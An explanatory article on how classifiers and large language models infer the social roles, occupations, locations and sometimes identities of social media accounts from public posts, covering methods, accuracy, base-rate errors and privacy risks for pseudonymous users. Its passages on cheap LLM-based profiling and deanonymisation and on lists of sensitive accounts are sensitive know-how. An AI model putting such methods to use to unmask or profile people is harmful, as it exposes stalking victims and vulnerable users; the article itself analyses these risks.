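# Inferring the social roles and identities of social media accounts from their public posts: methods, errors and privacy risks

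## What does it mean to infer a social role from public posts?

Social role inference means using software to work out what part a social media account's owner plays in society, such as journalist, government official, celebrity, company or ordinary member of the public. The software analyzes the account's public content, mainly its recent posts and its description (the short text the owner writes for the profile page, also called the bio), and assigns the account to a category, called its role label. Researchers have built such classifiers since the early 2010s, mostly for Twitter (now X), which for years gave outsiders cheap access to its data. People can now use large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, to do the same job on request, and also to guess where an author lives or works and sometimes who the author is.

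### One account, three tasks

Suppose there is an account called Slack Water. It is an invention, and so is its owner. The description reads "Council meetings, tides, too much coffee. Opinions my own." Three of the posts are:

- "Five hours in the chamber and they put the vote off again. Copy due at six."
- "Swing bridge stuck open, so I walked to work along the east quay."
- "Ten years ago today: my first byline, half a page on the lifeboat station's new roof."

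The account's owner never states a job but is probably a news reporter, because the posts use the newspaper words "copy" and "byline" and describe sitting through five hours of council business with a deadline at six. They also mention a port with a swing bridge, an east quay and a lifeboat station, which narrows the town to a handful of places. If the town has only one newspaper, a reader can infer the employer. The last post also gives a date, so anyone who finds the article about the roof in the paper's archive for that day will see its writer's name.

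Role labelling means picking a category from a list, here "news reporter". Thousands of people share that label, so it identifies nobody on its own. Attribute inference means guessing facts the author did not state, here the town and the employer, without a fixed list of answers. Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account (one run under a stable name that is not the owner's legal name) to a named person, or to another account of the same person. In this example, the posts supplied the clues, but the name came from the newspaper's archive. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes deanonymisation as profiling followed by matching, so a good guess at someone's job and town is a step towards finding their name.

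A guess about someone's social role based on their public posts could be wrong. An account owner who posts about having copy due at six might be a newspaper journalist, or might have left the paper years ago to write press releases for the council.

Slack Water's owner is no more reticent than most people. Pew Research Center's *Jobs, hobbies top the list* examined the profiles of 1,021 US adults with Twitter accounts active in January 2022. Only 23% mentioned a job or occupation, so for roughly three users in four, a label has to come from something else. About half (51%) gave a real place in the United States, 8% named an employer or other organisation, and 27% wrote nothing beyond the required names. Among the quarter of users with the most followers, 37% listed an occupation, compared with 19% of the rest. The sample may miss the most guarded users, because participants had volunteered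 their account names to Pew's researchers.

### Roles, accounts and text

"Identity" has several meanings in sociology, including the culture of a people and a sense of belonging to a social category. Huang and Carley (2020) trained a classifier to sort Twitter accounts into seven classes. Their paper, *Discover Your Social Identity from What You Tweet*, defines identity more narrowly as the roles that individuals or groups play in society. The definition includes groups because a newspaper's official account has a role, just as its reporters do.

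Giving each account one label is a fairly strong simplification. *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (Pathak, Madani and Joseph, 2021) quotes the bio of Joe Biden, then US president, in which he also presents himself as a husband, dad and "pop". The paper's method splits a bio wherever the writer put a comma, full stop or similar divider, and treats each piece as a separate identifier. It finds one identifier in "I am a black woman" and two in "I am black, and a woman", so the writer decides where one identity stops.

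People may also present different roles on different accounts. Huang and Carley imagine a woman who is a mother on Facebook, an entrepreneur on Twitter and a policewoman on a second Twitter account. Their classifier treats each account as a separate user. If Slack Water's owner kept another account for family photographs, a classifier could correctly label one account "news reporter" and the other "regular user". Each label describes an account, and drawing conclusions about the person from it requires a further inference.

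Content-only profiling uses only an account's description and posts. Huang and Carley, for example, use the description and up to twenty recent tweets per account. They leave out follower counts, the network of who follows whom, profile pictures and metadata, such as a post's time or location tag.

Role labelling often uses account information other than the content of posts, and two 2026 studies use methods that can assign labels without reading any posts. *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (De Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia, 2026) sorts about 766,000 accounts into persons, organisations, products and other types by their names and handles, partly with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, and also groups them by follower count. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) separates media accounts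 from the rest by searching usernames, display names and bios for words such as "channel" or "newspaper", with manual corrections for cases such as parody accounts.

The distinction matters because text is the easiest part of an account to copy. Reconstructing a network of followers requires the platform's cooperation or a lot of crawling, whereas posts are reproduced in quotations, screenshots, search results and archives. Their words also keep their meaning when the rest of the account is missing. Slack Water's owner can switch off location tags, hide the follower list where the platform allows it and use a cartoon as a portrait, but "copy due at six" will still point to a newsroom. X's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues platforms' legal terms, lets users choose a pseudonym but keeps their display name and username always public.

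### Who wants role labels

Role labels are useful to researchers who study disinformation. Huang and Carley point out that false stories reach more people when news agencies or celebrities spread them, so it helps to identify those accounts and any automated accounts posing as news outlets. Researchers can also use labels to check whether corrections from official accounts are reaching the public. Labels also help people who build bot detectors reduce false alarms. News agencies and celebrities often post through automated services or teams of staff, and may have many more followers than accounts they follow, so they look like bots.

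When a story breaks, hundreds or thousands of posts can arrive each minute, according to *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering* (Zubiaga, 2018), and a journalist looking for a witness needs to filter out other journalists. Seriously Rapid Source Review, a tool that its developers tested on the 2011 England riots, sorts users into organisations, journalists or bloggers, and ordinary people, using network and activity data as well as text.

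Marketers want to know who is talking about a product. Brandwatch, which sells social media analysis, labels Twitter authors by profession, account type, interests, gender and location, using what it says is information from their own bios. Clients can then look for influential people in an industry or see which occupations discuss a brand. In its launch announcement, the company calls the data "incredibly accurate" but gives no error rate. Advertising research offers a better-documented reason to separate account types. De Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia found that audience responses to sponsored posts from institutions follow a different pattern from responses to posts by individuals, so a forecast that treats them as one group misses that difference.

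Governments also keep records by role. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Publicly Available Social Media Monitoring and Situational Awareness Initiative System of Records* (2015) says the department's operations centre may collect the names, affiliations, titles and user IDs of certain kinds of people from public social media. They include senior officials, government and company spokespersons, and "anchors, newscasters, or on-scene reporters". The stated purpose is to give decision-makers reliable information about disasters and terrorism, and the notice allows collection when a name makes a report more credible or helps agencies coordinate. That need is reasonable, since a flood warning from a county spokesperson deserves more weight than the same warning from a stranger. But the collection also creates a searchable file of named reporters, which the department keeps for five years.

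### Precision, recall and base rates

Most purpose-built classifiers learn from training data, which are examples already labeled with the right answer. For example, a classifier given several hundred reporters' accounts and several thousand accounts of other people learns which words tend to distinguish the two groups.

Recall and precision measure how well the classifier works. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new accounts belong to reporters. The classifier finds 9 of them but also labels 5% of the other 990, or about 50 accounts, as reporters. Its recall, the share of true reporters it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its reporter labels that are correct, is 9 out of 59, or about 15%.

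Now run the same software on 1,000 accounts of which 500 belong to reporters. It finds 450 of them and mislabels 25 of the others, and precision jumps to 95%. Nothing about the classifier has changed. What changed is the base rate, the share of reporters in the population. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and a rate *f* at which the software wrongly gives the label to outsiders:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

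Real base rates tend to be low. McCorriston, Jurgens and Ruths (2015) found that organisations made up 9.4% of a sample of more than 20,000 active, mostly English-language Twitter accounts. A classifier for organisations with the same *r* and *f* as above would have a precision of about 65% on that sample. In the Hezbollah study, 844 of 8,148 accounts (10.4%) received the media label. That share would surely be smaller among accounts picked at random. A precision figure from one population therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

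Which error matters more depends on the task. Zubiaga explains that journalists want a few reliable sources rather than all of them, so high precision with low recall suits them. The review reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.32 for Seriously Rapid Source Review in sorting users by role, but Marketing Mag's *Twitter-combing tool to help journalists find breaking news* attributes the 89% to finding eyewitnesses, which is probably correct. An agency that wants to find every member of a class would prefer high recall even with low precision, and the people it mislabels bear the consequences.

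### Who relies on pseudonyms

Privacy Guides (2025), a privacy advocacy site, argues that pseudonyms can help protect people from stalkers. A stalker usually knows the victim's legal name and can easily find an account under that name, even after the victim has blocked them. A legal name can also link an account to other records. Pathak and colleagues used Twitter accounts that earlier researchers had matched to US voter registrations by first name, last name and place. Those researchers matched only about 0.5% of some 300 million voter records, but each match linked the account to an age, a sex, a county and sometimes a party.

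*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Dog* (Peddinti, Ross and Cappos, 2014) measured how many people on Twitter withhold their names. The researchers drew 100,000 accounts at random from a 2010 collection and discarded those that were deactivated, short-lived, non-English or likely spam, which left 50,173. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether each account's name and screen name contained a first name, a last name, both or neither. Two workers judged every account, and a third judged those on which they disagreed.

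Of the accounts, 5.9% gave neither a first nor a last name and had no profile link that might identify the owner. The researchers call these anonymous, but "pseudonymous" is more exact because every Twitter account has a stable screen name. Another 20% gave a first or last name but not both, 67.9% gave both, and 6.2% were unclassifiable, including accounts of organisations. In a later summary, *User Anonymity on Twitter*, Peddinti, Ross and Cappos (2017) say the combined 26% with no name or only a partial name is probably an underestimate, because some full names are fake. The 5.9% could also be too high, because some "anonymous" owners may have named themselves in tweets, which the workers did not see. The filters also excluded 42,515 short-lived accounts, among which throwaway pseudonyms may well be common. The figures describe established English-language accounts of the early 2010s and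 should not be applied to X today.

The 2014 study also compared the followers of 50 accounts on sensitive subjects with those of 20 accounts on ordinary ones such as films, news and babies. Between 6.6% and 8.9% of followers in the ordinary categories were anonymous. The share was 37.3% for pornography accounts and at least 21.6% for marijuana, Islamophobia, and gay and lesbian accounts. White supremacist and gun accounts, though also sensitive, had surprisingly many followers who used their full names. The researchers could not tell whether people take a pseudonym in order to follow sensitive accounts or feel freer to follow them once they have one.

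Anonymous users also tweeted more than people who gave their full names, with a median of 423 tweets against 145 in the pooled sample, which over-represents followers of sensitive accounts. They were slightly less likely to hide their tweets from the public (10.2% against 13.1%). People who withhold their names therefore leave more public text for profiling methods that use only content.

Peddinti, Ross and Cappos (2017), in *Mining Anonymity*, automated the name judgement and applied it to about 404 million followers of 93,042 accounts. Their classifier used names and other profile data, including follower counts, but no tweets. They tuned it to a precision of 90% for anonymous accounts, which gave a recall of 24.4%. The low recall was tolerable because they only needed to compare accounts by their followers. They suspected an account of being sensitive when the share of its followers detected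 as anonymous exceeded 0.0575*x* + 0.0078, where *x* is the share detected as identifiable. With 40% identifiable followers, the threshold is about 3.1%. This threshold is loose, with 59.3% of the accounts above it, so the researchers concentrated on accounts far from it.

Those accounts dealt with pornography and drugs, but also with depression, anorexia, self-harm and marital problems. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that police could use the method to narrow down investigations and that people in distress could find support through it, but the same list of accounts would also help a predator find those people.

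Pseudonyms protect abusers as well as their victims. Twitter's *What's in a name?* acknowledges users' complaints about harassment from anonymous accounts, but argues that anonymity alone does not cause harassment and that many people post abuse under their real name and face. *Real Name, Real Face, Real Talk?* (2025) found that users of Mastodon, a decentralised social network, who disclose their real name and face tend to post less toxic content. These claims are compatible, but neither shows how much abuse a real-name rule would prevent.

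The effort of unmasking pseudonymous accounts has protected most of them so far. Anyone with an afternoon and a newspaper archive could name Slack Water's owner, but hardly anyone would bother. This is practical obscurity, an idea also found in court rulings on privacy, in which facts about a person are public but too scattered or difficult to collect. At three hours per account, investigating 10,000 accounts would take one person about fifteen years of full-time work. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to have a language model search the web for the owner, so 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. At that price, the remaining protection depends largely on how often the model gets the name right.

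## How does a classifier label an account from its description and tweets?

Huang and Carley's classifier converts the words of an account's description and recent tweets into numbers, combines them into one numerical summary, and uses that summary to calculate a probability for each of seven roles. It then assigns the account the role with the highest probability. Earlier researchers tried several other kinds of evidence, including the names that strangers give an account.

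### Earlier methods

Sharma, Ghosh and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Who-is-Who in the Twitter Social Network*, used Twitter lists to infer who people were because they doubted that people's own words were a good guide. Since late 2009, lists had let users group accounts under a title such as "Music" or "Politics". An account that dozens of strangers have listed under "journalists" probably belongs to a journalist. Many bios contain little information, and nobody checks them. The comedian Jimmy Fallon's bio described him as an astrophysicist. Tweets are often everyday conversation, and the most common words in the actor Ashton Kutcher's tweets included "love", "people" and "time".

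The method used the names, and any descriptions, of about 88 million Twitter lists. It split run-together titles such as "TennisPlayers", dropped filler words, kept nouns and adjectives, and ranked these by how often they recurred across the lists containing an account. The output was a ranked set of words, with no fixed classes. The words correctly identified the party and state of all 84 US senators then on Twitter. They also identified many committee seats, including 21 of the 22 that these senators held on the Appropriations Committee.

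This method's weakness is that it covers few accounts. Of 54 million accounts, only 1.3 million (about 2.5%) appeared on at least ten lists, the minimum the researchers set for a reliable result. Those accounts included nearly 80% of the million most followed, so the method worked mainly for famous people. It also depended on free access to Twitter's data. The public version no longer works because of changes to that access since 2023, according to *who is who*, a notice from MPI-SWS, the German research institute that developed the service.

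Another approach was to count what people do. Uddin, Imran and Sajjad (2014), in *Understanding Types of Users on Twitter*, used 17 measures of profile and behaviour, such as how many links, hashtags and replies an account posts, to sort 716 accounts into six types: personal, professional, business, spam, news feed and viral marketing. Their classifier found 94% of the professional users, and 87% of its "professional" labels were correct. It found only 43% of the news feeds, and 51% of its "news feed" labels were correct. Only 19 accounts were personal, so the results for that type mean little. Counts can help to separate a busy shop from an automated feed, but a reporter and a lawyer who tweet in similar patterns would probably both be labelled "professional".

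Beller, Knowles and colleagues (2014), in *I'm a Belieber*, searched for tweets containing "I am a" or "I'm a" followed by a single word. They found that 63,858 different words followed these phrases among 85 million users who had chosen English as their language. The most common was "little", but 559 people called themselves teachers and 556 writers. The researchers picked about thirty roles, including doctor, vegetarian, pessimist and "belieber" (a fan of the singer Justin Bieber).

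They then removed the tweets that stated the role and trained a classifier for each role on the words in up to 200 other tweets per person. Every test mixed equal numbers of self-declared role holders and random users, so guessing would score 50%. For most roles the classifier did significantly better than that, which shows that tweets can reveal a person's role without stating it. Words that indicated a role included "story" for writers, "mixtape" for rappers and "shift" for nurses. Some of the training data was wrong because the search also matched someone quoting a *Star Trek* doctor and people who wrote "I'm a mother" followed by an expletive. The second error made a swear word one of the strongest signs of motherhood.

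The second experiment used the word "my". The researchers took nouns that follow "doctor's" or "barber's" unusually often in Google's collection of web phrases, then looked for people tweeting "my patient" or "my scissors". They excluded "my chart" because the only matching tweet was about a top-ten list. Five crowd workers judged whether the author of each remaining tweet seemed to hold the role, and the researchers kept the cases with strong agreement. Classifiers trained on those people's tweets reached 70–90% accuracy for several roles, again on balanced tests. Few test sets had more than 40 people, so in most of them a single person could change the result by at least 2.5 points. The phrase "my first byline", written by Slack Water's owner, is the same kind of clue.

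Priante, Hiemstra and colleagues (2016), in *#WhoAmI in 160 Characters?*, trained classifiers on descriptions alone, using 2,633 from participants in a men's health campaign and from random users. They used five classes of identity: relational (such as a father or a fan), occupational, political, ethnic or religious, and stigmatised. A description could belong to several classes or none. The occupational class included hobbies and interests, so "Big fan of pizza!" counted as occupational.

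The study measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision *p* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. For political identities, the best classifier had a precision of 0.60 but found only a fifth of the true cases, which gives an F1 of 0.30. Its F1 was much higher for occupational (0.77) and relational (0.70) identities. One likely reason is that only 4% of the descriptions expressed a political identity, against 36% for an occupational one, so the classifier had few political examples to learn from. When the researchers merged the political, ethnic or religious, and stigmatised classes, F1 for the combined class was 0.60. The method doesn't work for people who write no description, and the researchers had discarded 30% of the profiles they collected for that reason.

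*A Hybrid Model for Role-related User Classification on Twitter* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes TwiRole, which classifies accounts as male, female or brand using their name, description, follower numbers, tweets and profile picture. It was 89.9% accurate on 6,000 accounts, 2,000 from each class. Accuracy fell to 83.7% without the image-recognition network that analysed profile pictures and to 87.0% without names, but only to 89.7% without the description features. The dataset included only accounts whose human labels had the highest confidence score, which probably made the task easier. Names and faces are obvious clues to gender, but they would be less useful for distinguishing a reporter from a government official.

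### From words to numbers

Huang and Carley's software first replaces each word of the description and tweets with a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding. The starting numbers come from GloVe, a published table in which words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers, as "reporter" and "journalist" do. Training then adjusts the numbers to suit the task of labeling accounts.

Tweets contain many misspellings, hashtags and invented words that no table covers, so the software builds another 300 numbers from the letters of each word. It slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across three, four or five letters at a time and keeps the strongest response from each filter. The misspelling "jurnalist" shares the letters "nalist" with "journalist", so it sets off some of the same filters. Joining these 300 numbers to the 300 from the table gives 600 numbers per word.

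At this stage "copy" has the same numbers in "copy due at six" as in "send me a copy". The next component, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), supplies the context. It processes a text one word at a time while carrying forward a running state, a list of numbers that it updates at each word. One LSTM works from the first word to the last and another from the last to the first. If *xᵢ* is the embedding of word *i*, the two states are:

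*fᵢ* = LSTM(*xᵢ*, *fᵢ*₋₁)

*gᵢ* = LSTM(*xᵢ*, *gᵢ*₊₁)

Joining *fᵢ* and *gᵢ* gives a new list of 600 numbers for the word that reflects the words on both sides of it. This two-way arrangement is called a bidirectional LSTM. In Slack Water's tweet, the numbers for "copy" would now depend partly on "due at six".

### Attention to words, tweets and fields

Most words in a tweet give no hint of the author's role. Attention is a calculation that lets some words count for more than others. It relies on a function called softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

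softmax(*zᵢ*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*zₙ*))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Let *H* be a table with one row of numbers for each word in a text. The software multiplies *H* by three learned tables to produce a query, a key and a value for every word, which make up the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. It then calculates:

head = softmax(*QKᵀ* / √*d*) *V*

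The product *QKᵀ* compares each word's query with every word's key and gives a relevance score for each pair. The software divides the scores by the square root of *d*, the length of a query or key, which is 100 in this model, so the divisor is 10. Without that step, large scores could give one word nearly all the weight. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and multiplying by *V* gives each word a weighted average of the values of all the words in the text. A word that gets high weights throughout the text strongly influences the result.

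The model does this six times in parallel, with different learned tables each time, so that each "head" can pick up a different kind of pattern. It joins the six results and multiplies them by one more learned table, *W*ₒ:

MultiHead(*H*) = [head₁, …, head₆] *W*ₒ

The classifier then averages over the words to get one list of 600 numbers for each text. It represents the account by one list for its description and up to twenty lists for its tweets.

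The same operation, with its own learned tables, then runs across the tweets. It could give the tweet about copy a high weight and the one about the swing bridge a low weight. A weighted average combines the tweets into a single summary that doesn't depend on their order. Huang and Carley added another LSTM to capture the order but saw no significant gain.

A third round of attention combines two fields, the description summary and the tweet summary. If an account's description is uninformative, the model can give more weight to its tweets. The result is *R*, a list of 600 numbers that represents the whole account.

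Huang and Carley illustrate the process with a congressman's account from their test data. The model gave high weights to the words "congressman" and "legislation" in his description. Of his twenty tweets, it gave the most weight to the eighth and fourteenth, because they included words such as "legislation" and "bipartisan". It gave less weight to the fifth, which had only general words such as "car". These weights are averages over the model's six heads, which the researchers call an approximation. The example shows where the model put its weight in one well-chosen case. To prove that "bipartisan" decided the label, the researchers would have had to remove the word and see whether the label changed.

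### Choosing among seven roles

The last step multiplies *R* by a learned table *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, and applies softmax:

*P* = softmax(*WR* + *b*)

*P* contains seven probabilities, one each for news media, news reporter, government official, celebrity, company, sport and regular user. Slack Water might get 0.70 for news reporter and 0.20 for regular user, with the remaining 0.10 spread over the other five. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, no account can be labeled "none of these". A teacher or a priest must therefore get one of the seven labels, most likely "regular user".

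Before training, the learned tables contain mostly arbitrary numbers, so the labels are useless. During training, the software labels accounts whose roles people have already determined and calculates a penalty for each, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct role. For a reporter's account, the penalty is 0.36 if the software gives "news reporter" a probability of 0.70, and 3.0 if it gives 0.05. The software adjusts all its numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over ten passes through the data, and the researchers keep the version that does best on a separate set of accounts.

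### The training data

Huang and Carley collected two datasets in November 2018. The larger one has 156,746 verified and 376,371 unverified accounts, drawn from a sample of Twitter's public stream. Verification then meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a notable account, so the researchers treated it as a rough sign of a public figure. This gave them a label for every account without paying anyone to do the labelling. Twitter, now X, has since sold the check mark to subscribers, so this method would no longer work.

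The smaller dataset covers the seven roles, with 11,846 accounts for training, 500 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test. The researchers took news outlets, reporters and officials from official websites, searched Twitter for celebrities, companies and sports accounts, and picked regular users at random from the public stream. Two people labelled each account independently, and the researchers kept only the accounts on which they agreed.

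These choices probably favour the classifier. Accounts that two people label the same way tend to be clear cases, and reporters on official websites are likely to present themselves as reporters. The paper's examples include journalists from the *New York Times* and the Associated Press. Slack Water, which has a half-joking bio and a cartoon for a portrait, is harder to label. The test set's mix of roles is also artificial, since 43% of its accounts belong to the six special roles.

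### Accuracy

The test accounts are unevenly divided among the classes, so a program that ignored the text and always chose the most common class would be right for 70.7% of accounts on verified status and 56.8% on the seven roles. Its macro-F1 would be much lower, because macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes and counts small classes as much as large ones. A program that labelled everyone a regular user would have a macro-F1 of only about 10% on the seven roles.

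The table gives Huang and Carley's main results beside that baseline, in per cent.

| Method | Verified status: accuracy | Seven roles: accuracy | Seven roles: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the commonest class | 70.7 | 56.8 | 10.3 |
| Linear support vector machine | 90.6 | 85.9 | 80.2 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention, all text merged | 93.2 | 87.3 | 83.4 |
| Full model | 94.2 | 89.5 | 86.1 |
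| Full model without attention | 93.8 | 87.0 | 83.3 |
| Full model without the description | 92.4 | 86.7 | 81.6 |
| Full model without tweets | 91.6 | 84.2 | 78.4 |
| Full model with pretraining on verified status | – | 91.6 | 88.6 |

The support vector machine is a much simpler method. It merges the description and tweets into one text, counts the words, gives more weight to words that few accounts use, and draws a straight boundary between classes. It ignores word order, yet it labels 85.9% of accounts correctly, compared with 89.5% for the full model. Word choice therefore provides most of the information a classifier needs, and a person with an ordinary laptop could have extracted it years before neural networks became common.

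The full model's advantage is real but modest. With 1,000 test accounts, chance could shift a figure such as 89.5% by about two points in either direction, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Removing the letter-based embeddings, for example, lowered accuracy by only half a point, or five accounts. The model is particularly poor at distinguishing celebrities from regular users.

### What if the description is blank?

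Accuracy on the seven roles fell from 89.5% to 86.7% without descriptions and to 84.2% without tweets, so tweets are somewhat more informative. More importantly, the information in the two overlaps heavily, since either one provides most of the improvement over the 56.8% baseline.

Leaving the description blank does little to help someone avoid a label. When the experiment withheld descriptions from the classifier, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so about 28 fewer accounts in 1,000 were labelled correctly. Macro-F1 fell by 4.5 points, which suggests that the classifier's performance dropped more for special roles than for regular users. A reporter may therefore gain slightly more from a blank description than the average user. However, the experiment withheld descriptions for all accounts, so it did not isolate people who choose to leave the field blank, and they may also tweet differently.

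Slack Water's bio mentions council meetings but no job, so deleting it would remove only a weak clue. Deleting the tweet about copy would matter more. Waiting might have the same effect, because the classifier uses only the twenty latest tweets and newer ones will eventually replace that one. But waiting is poor protection, since anyone running such software can raise the limit.

### Fewer hand-labelled accounts

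Finding and labelling thousands of reporters, officials and celebrities is slow, so Huang and Carley reduced the labelling needed through transfer learning, which means training a model on one task and then adapting it to another. They first trained the network to separate verified from unverified accounts, leaving out everyone in the seven-role dataset. They then replaced the two-output final layer with a seven-output one. They trained the new layer by itself for three passes through the data, then trained the whole network on the seven roles as before.

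This pretraining raised accuracy to 91.6%. The two tasks overlap, because the language that marks a public figure also helps to separate officials and news outlets from regular users. Pretraining helped most when hand labels were scarce. With 20% of the training labels, about 2,400 accounts, the pretrained model had an accuracy of 88.8% and a macro-F1 of 83.9%, slightly below the original model trained on all the labels. With 30%, it reached 90.5% and 86.3%, slightly above the original model.

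A large supply of free but crude labels can replace most of the expensive, precise ones. A small research group, a company or a police unit could label 2,400 accounts within weeks.

### Use on millions of accounts

Within two years of collecting that data, the same researchers applied the seven role labels to roughly 5.4 million Twitter users. For *Disinformation and Misinformation on Twitter during the Novel Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), Huang and Carley collected 67.4 million tweets about the virus from 12 million users between late January and early March 2020, and labelled the users who mainly used English. Their profiling system now used the list of accounts each user followed as well as up to 200 of the user's recent tweets, and it also predicted country and political leaning. They report 95.4% accuracy for the role labels on a separate test set.

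The system labelled 96.4% of the English-speaking users as regular, 1.2% as reporters, 1.1% as news agencies and 1.1% as government officials. News agencies and reporters together posted 38% of the 10,000 most retweeted tweets, and officials another 9%, but regular users posted 90 of the 100 most retweeted. Regular users started about 90% of the tweets that linked to sites on the researchers' lists of "fake news" publishers.

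Those findings depend on labels for small groups in a huge population. About 64,000 accounts received the reporter label. If the system had wrongly given that label to 1% of the regular users, more than 50,000 of those 64,000 labels would be wrong. The reported accuracy cannot rule this out, because it is an average over all the roles. Conclusions about the most retweeted tweets are somewhat more reliable, because reporters are far more common among the accounts that posted them and researchers could check the leading accounts by hand.

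### A different kind of pretraining

*Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* (Gligorić, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) uses a role classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT uses layers of attention instead of an LSTM and is already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia. Because Twitter bios differ from this kind of text, the researchers trained the model further on 52 million unlabeled account descriptions. They then trained it on descriptions that people had sorted into 13 categories, including healthcare, science, religion, news media, and government and politics.

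At least three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled each of 14,200 accounts in ten languages, with automatic translations for accounts that did not tweet in English. Each worker earned 50 cents per ten accounts, so three opinions on one account cost about 15 cents. At that rate, the 2,400 labels used for Huang and Carley's pretrained model would cost roughly $360 in wages.

Cheap labels are also less consistent. In a pilot, the workers' majority choice matched the researchers' choice in 82% of cases. In the languages the study kept, agreement between workers ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Huang and Carley's two labellers reached 0.96, but they had fewer categories and accounts that were easier to label.

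The best English version of the BERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.71, and the best multilingual version 0.56. Both are lower than the 0.78 that Huang and Carley's model achieved from descriptions alone. BERT is the more powerful model, so its lower scores are probably due to more categories, noisier labels and messier accounts. Scores were lowest for rare categories. The multilingual version often labelled religious accounts "other" and confused public services with politics. It was most reliable for healthcare, news media, and government and politics.

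The researchers nevertheless used the multilingual version to label 39.2 million users, everyone in a week of tweets about the pandemic whose description had at least three characters. They found that users in every category retweeted others in the same category more than chance would predict. Their main result, that health experts and governments gained the most attention during the crisis, relied on the accounts that people had labelled.

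Both classifiers can assign only the roles on their lists. Adding "teacher" to Huang and Carley's seven would require collecting and labeling teachers' accounts and retraining the model, whereas the user of a general-purpose language model can add the word to the request.

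## What can language models infer about an account without special training?

A general-purpose language model can label an account without learning from labelled accounts first. It is given a prompt, which is a written request that describes the categories in ordinary words and includes the account's posts. The same models can also guess facts that no one listed in advance, such as a person's height.

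### Categories in ordinary words

In a typical prompt, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, 2026) gave the model 50 randomly chosen tweets by one person and a list of occupational categories, and asked for exactly one category with no explanation. To infer hobbies instead, they changed a few words and replaced the list.

Someone could label Slack Water by giving a language model its posts and a list of Huang and Carley's seven roles plus "press officer". The prompt could also let the model answer "cannot tell". *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify Twitter users by the US Standard Occupational Classification, the government's list of jobs. The model had only the users' profile descriptions, and the prompt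 similarly allowed it to answer "NA" if a description was too vague or didn't belong to an individual.

Two of the study's researchers checked the model's results for 200 users, 66 of whom had an identifiable occupation. The model was right 93% of the time about whether a user's occupation could be identified, and 84.8% of the occupations it gave were reasonable. Both figures count an answer as wrong if either researcher objected to it.

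Prompting is especially convenient when the list of categories is long. A detailed version of the official classification has over a thousand occupations, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) explains that there is too little public labelled data to train a reliable classifier for them. Its method gives a language model a job title and employer from an online résumé, plus a few worked examples, and asks for the occupation and its eight-digit code. Models sometimes return codes that do not exist, so the software needs another step to handle them.

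### Cost and skill

Building a trained classifier takes labelled accounts, programming skill and time, but running it on each extra account then costs almost nothing. Prompting a language model takes less setup. Writing the prompt takes minutes, and a short script can run it on hundreds of accounts, but the user pays for each one. Davoudi and colleagues spent about $220 on all their models, which covered two other tasks besides guessing occupations and hobbies.

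For *Beyond Memorization*, an early test of how much language models can infer about people, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) paid about $20 to process 520 Reddit profiles, or roughly four cents each. At that price, labelling the 5.4 million Twitter users in Huang and Carley's pandemic study would cost about $200,000. Prompting therefore suits someone with a few thousand accounts or an unusual set of categories, while a trained classifier is still cheaper for covering a whole platform. An analyst can also combine the two methods by having a language model label a few thousand accounts and training a small classifier on those labels.

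Prompting a language model requires no labelled accounts for training, but anyone using this method still needs some to test it. Without them, they will get an answer for every account but won't know how many are wrong.

Staab and colleagues also compared prompting with training. From 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people, GPT-4 identified the person's gender correctly about 90% of the time. The best comparable entry in a 2018 research competition, trained on 3,000 labelled authors, reached 82%. The comparison is loose because the researchers had no access to the competition's test set and used part of its training set instead.

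The other comparison used census records instead of posts. GPT-4 had to guess one fact about a person, such as income, from a few others, such as occupation and area. It did almost as well as a classifier trained on about 100,000 records at guessing birthplace, income and sex. Language models have evidently learned a lot about which facts tend to go together. That helps them guess what a typical person with a given job earns, but it will mislead them about people who aren't typical.

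### How accurate are guesses about occupation?

Davoudi and colleagues tested how well language models could guess the occupations of 383 Twitter users from their tweets, without seeing their bios. All the users were verified, had more than 500 followers and a bio longer than 20 characters, and had posted at least 200 original tweets between 2018 and 2020. Two researchers labelled each person's occupation from the bio and tweets, and a third settled disagreements. The labels came from the official US occupational classification, using 18 broad groups and 38 narrower ones.

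The table gives the results in per cent. Weighted F1 averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to group size, so large groups dominate it. It isn't comparable with the macro-F1 figures for Huang and Carley's classifier.

| Method | 18 groups: accuracy | 18 groups: weighted F1 | 38 groups: accuracy | 38 groups: weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 51.5 |
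| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 35.8 | 43.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
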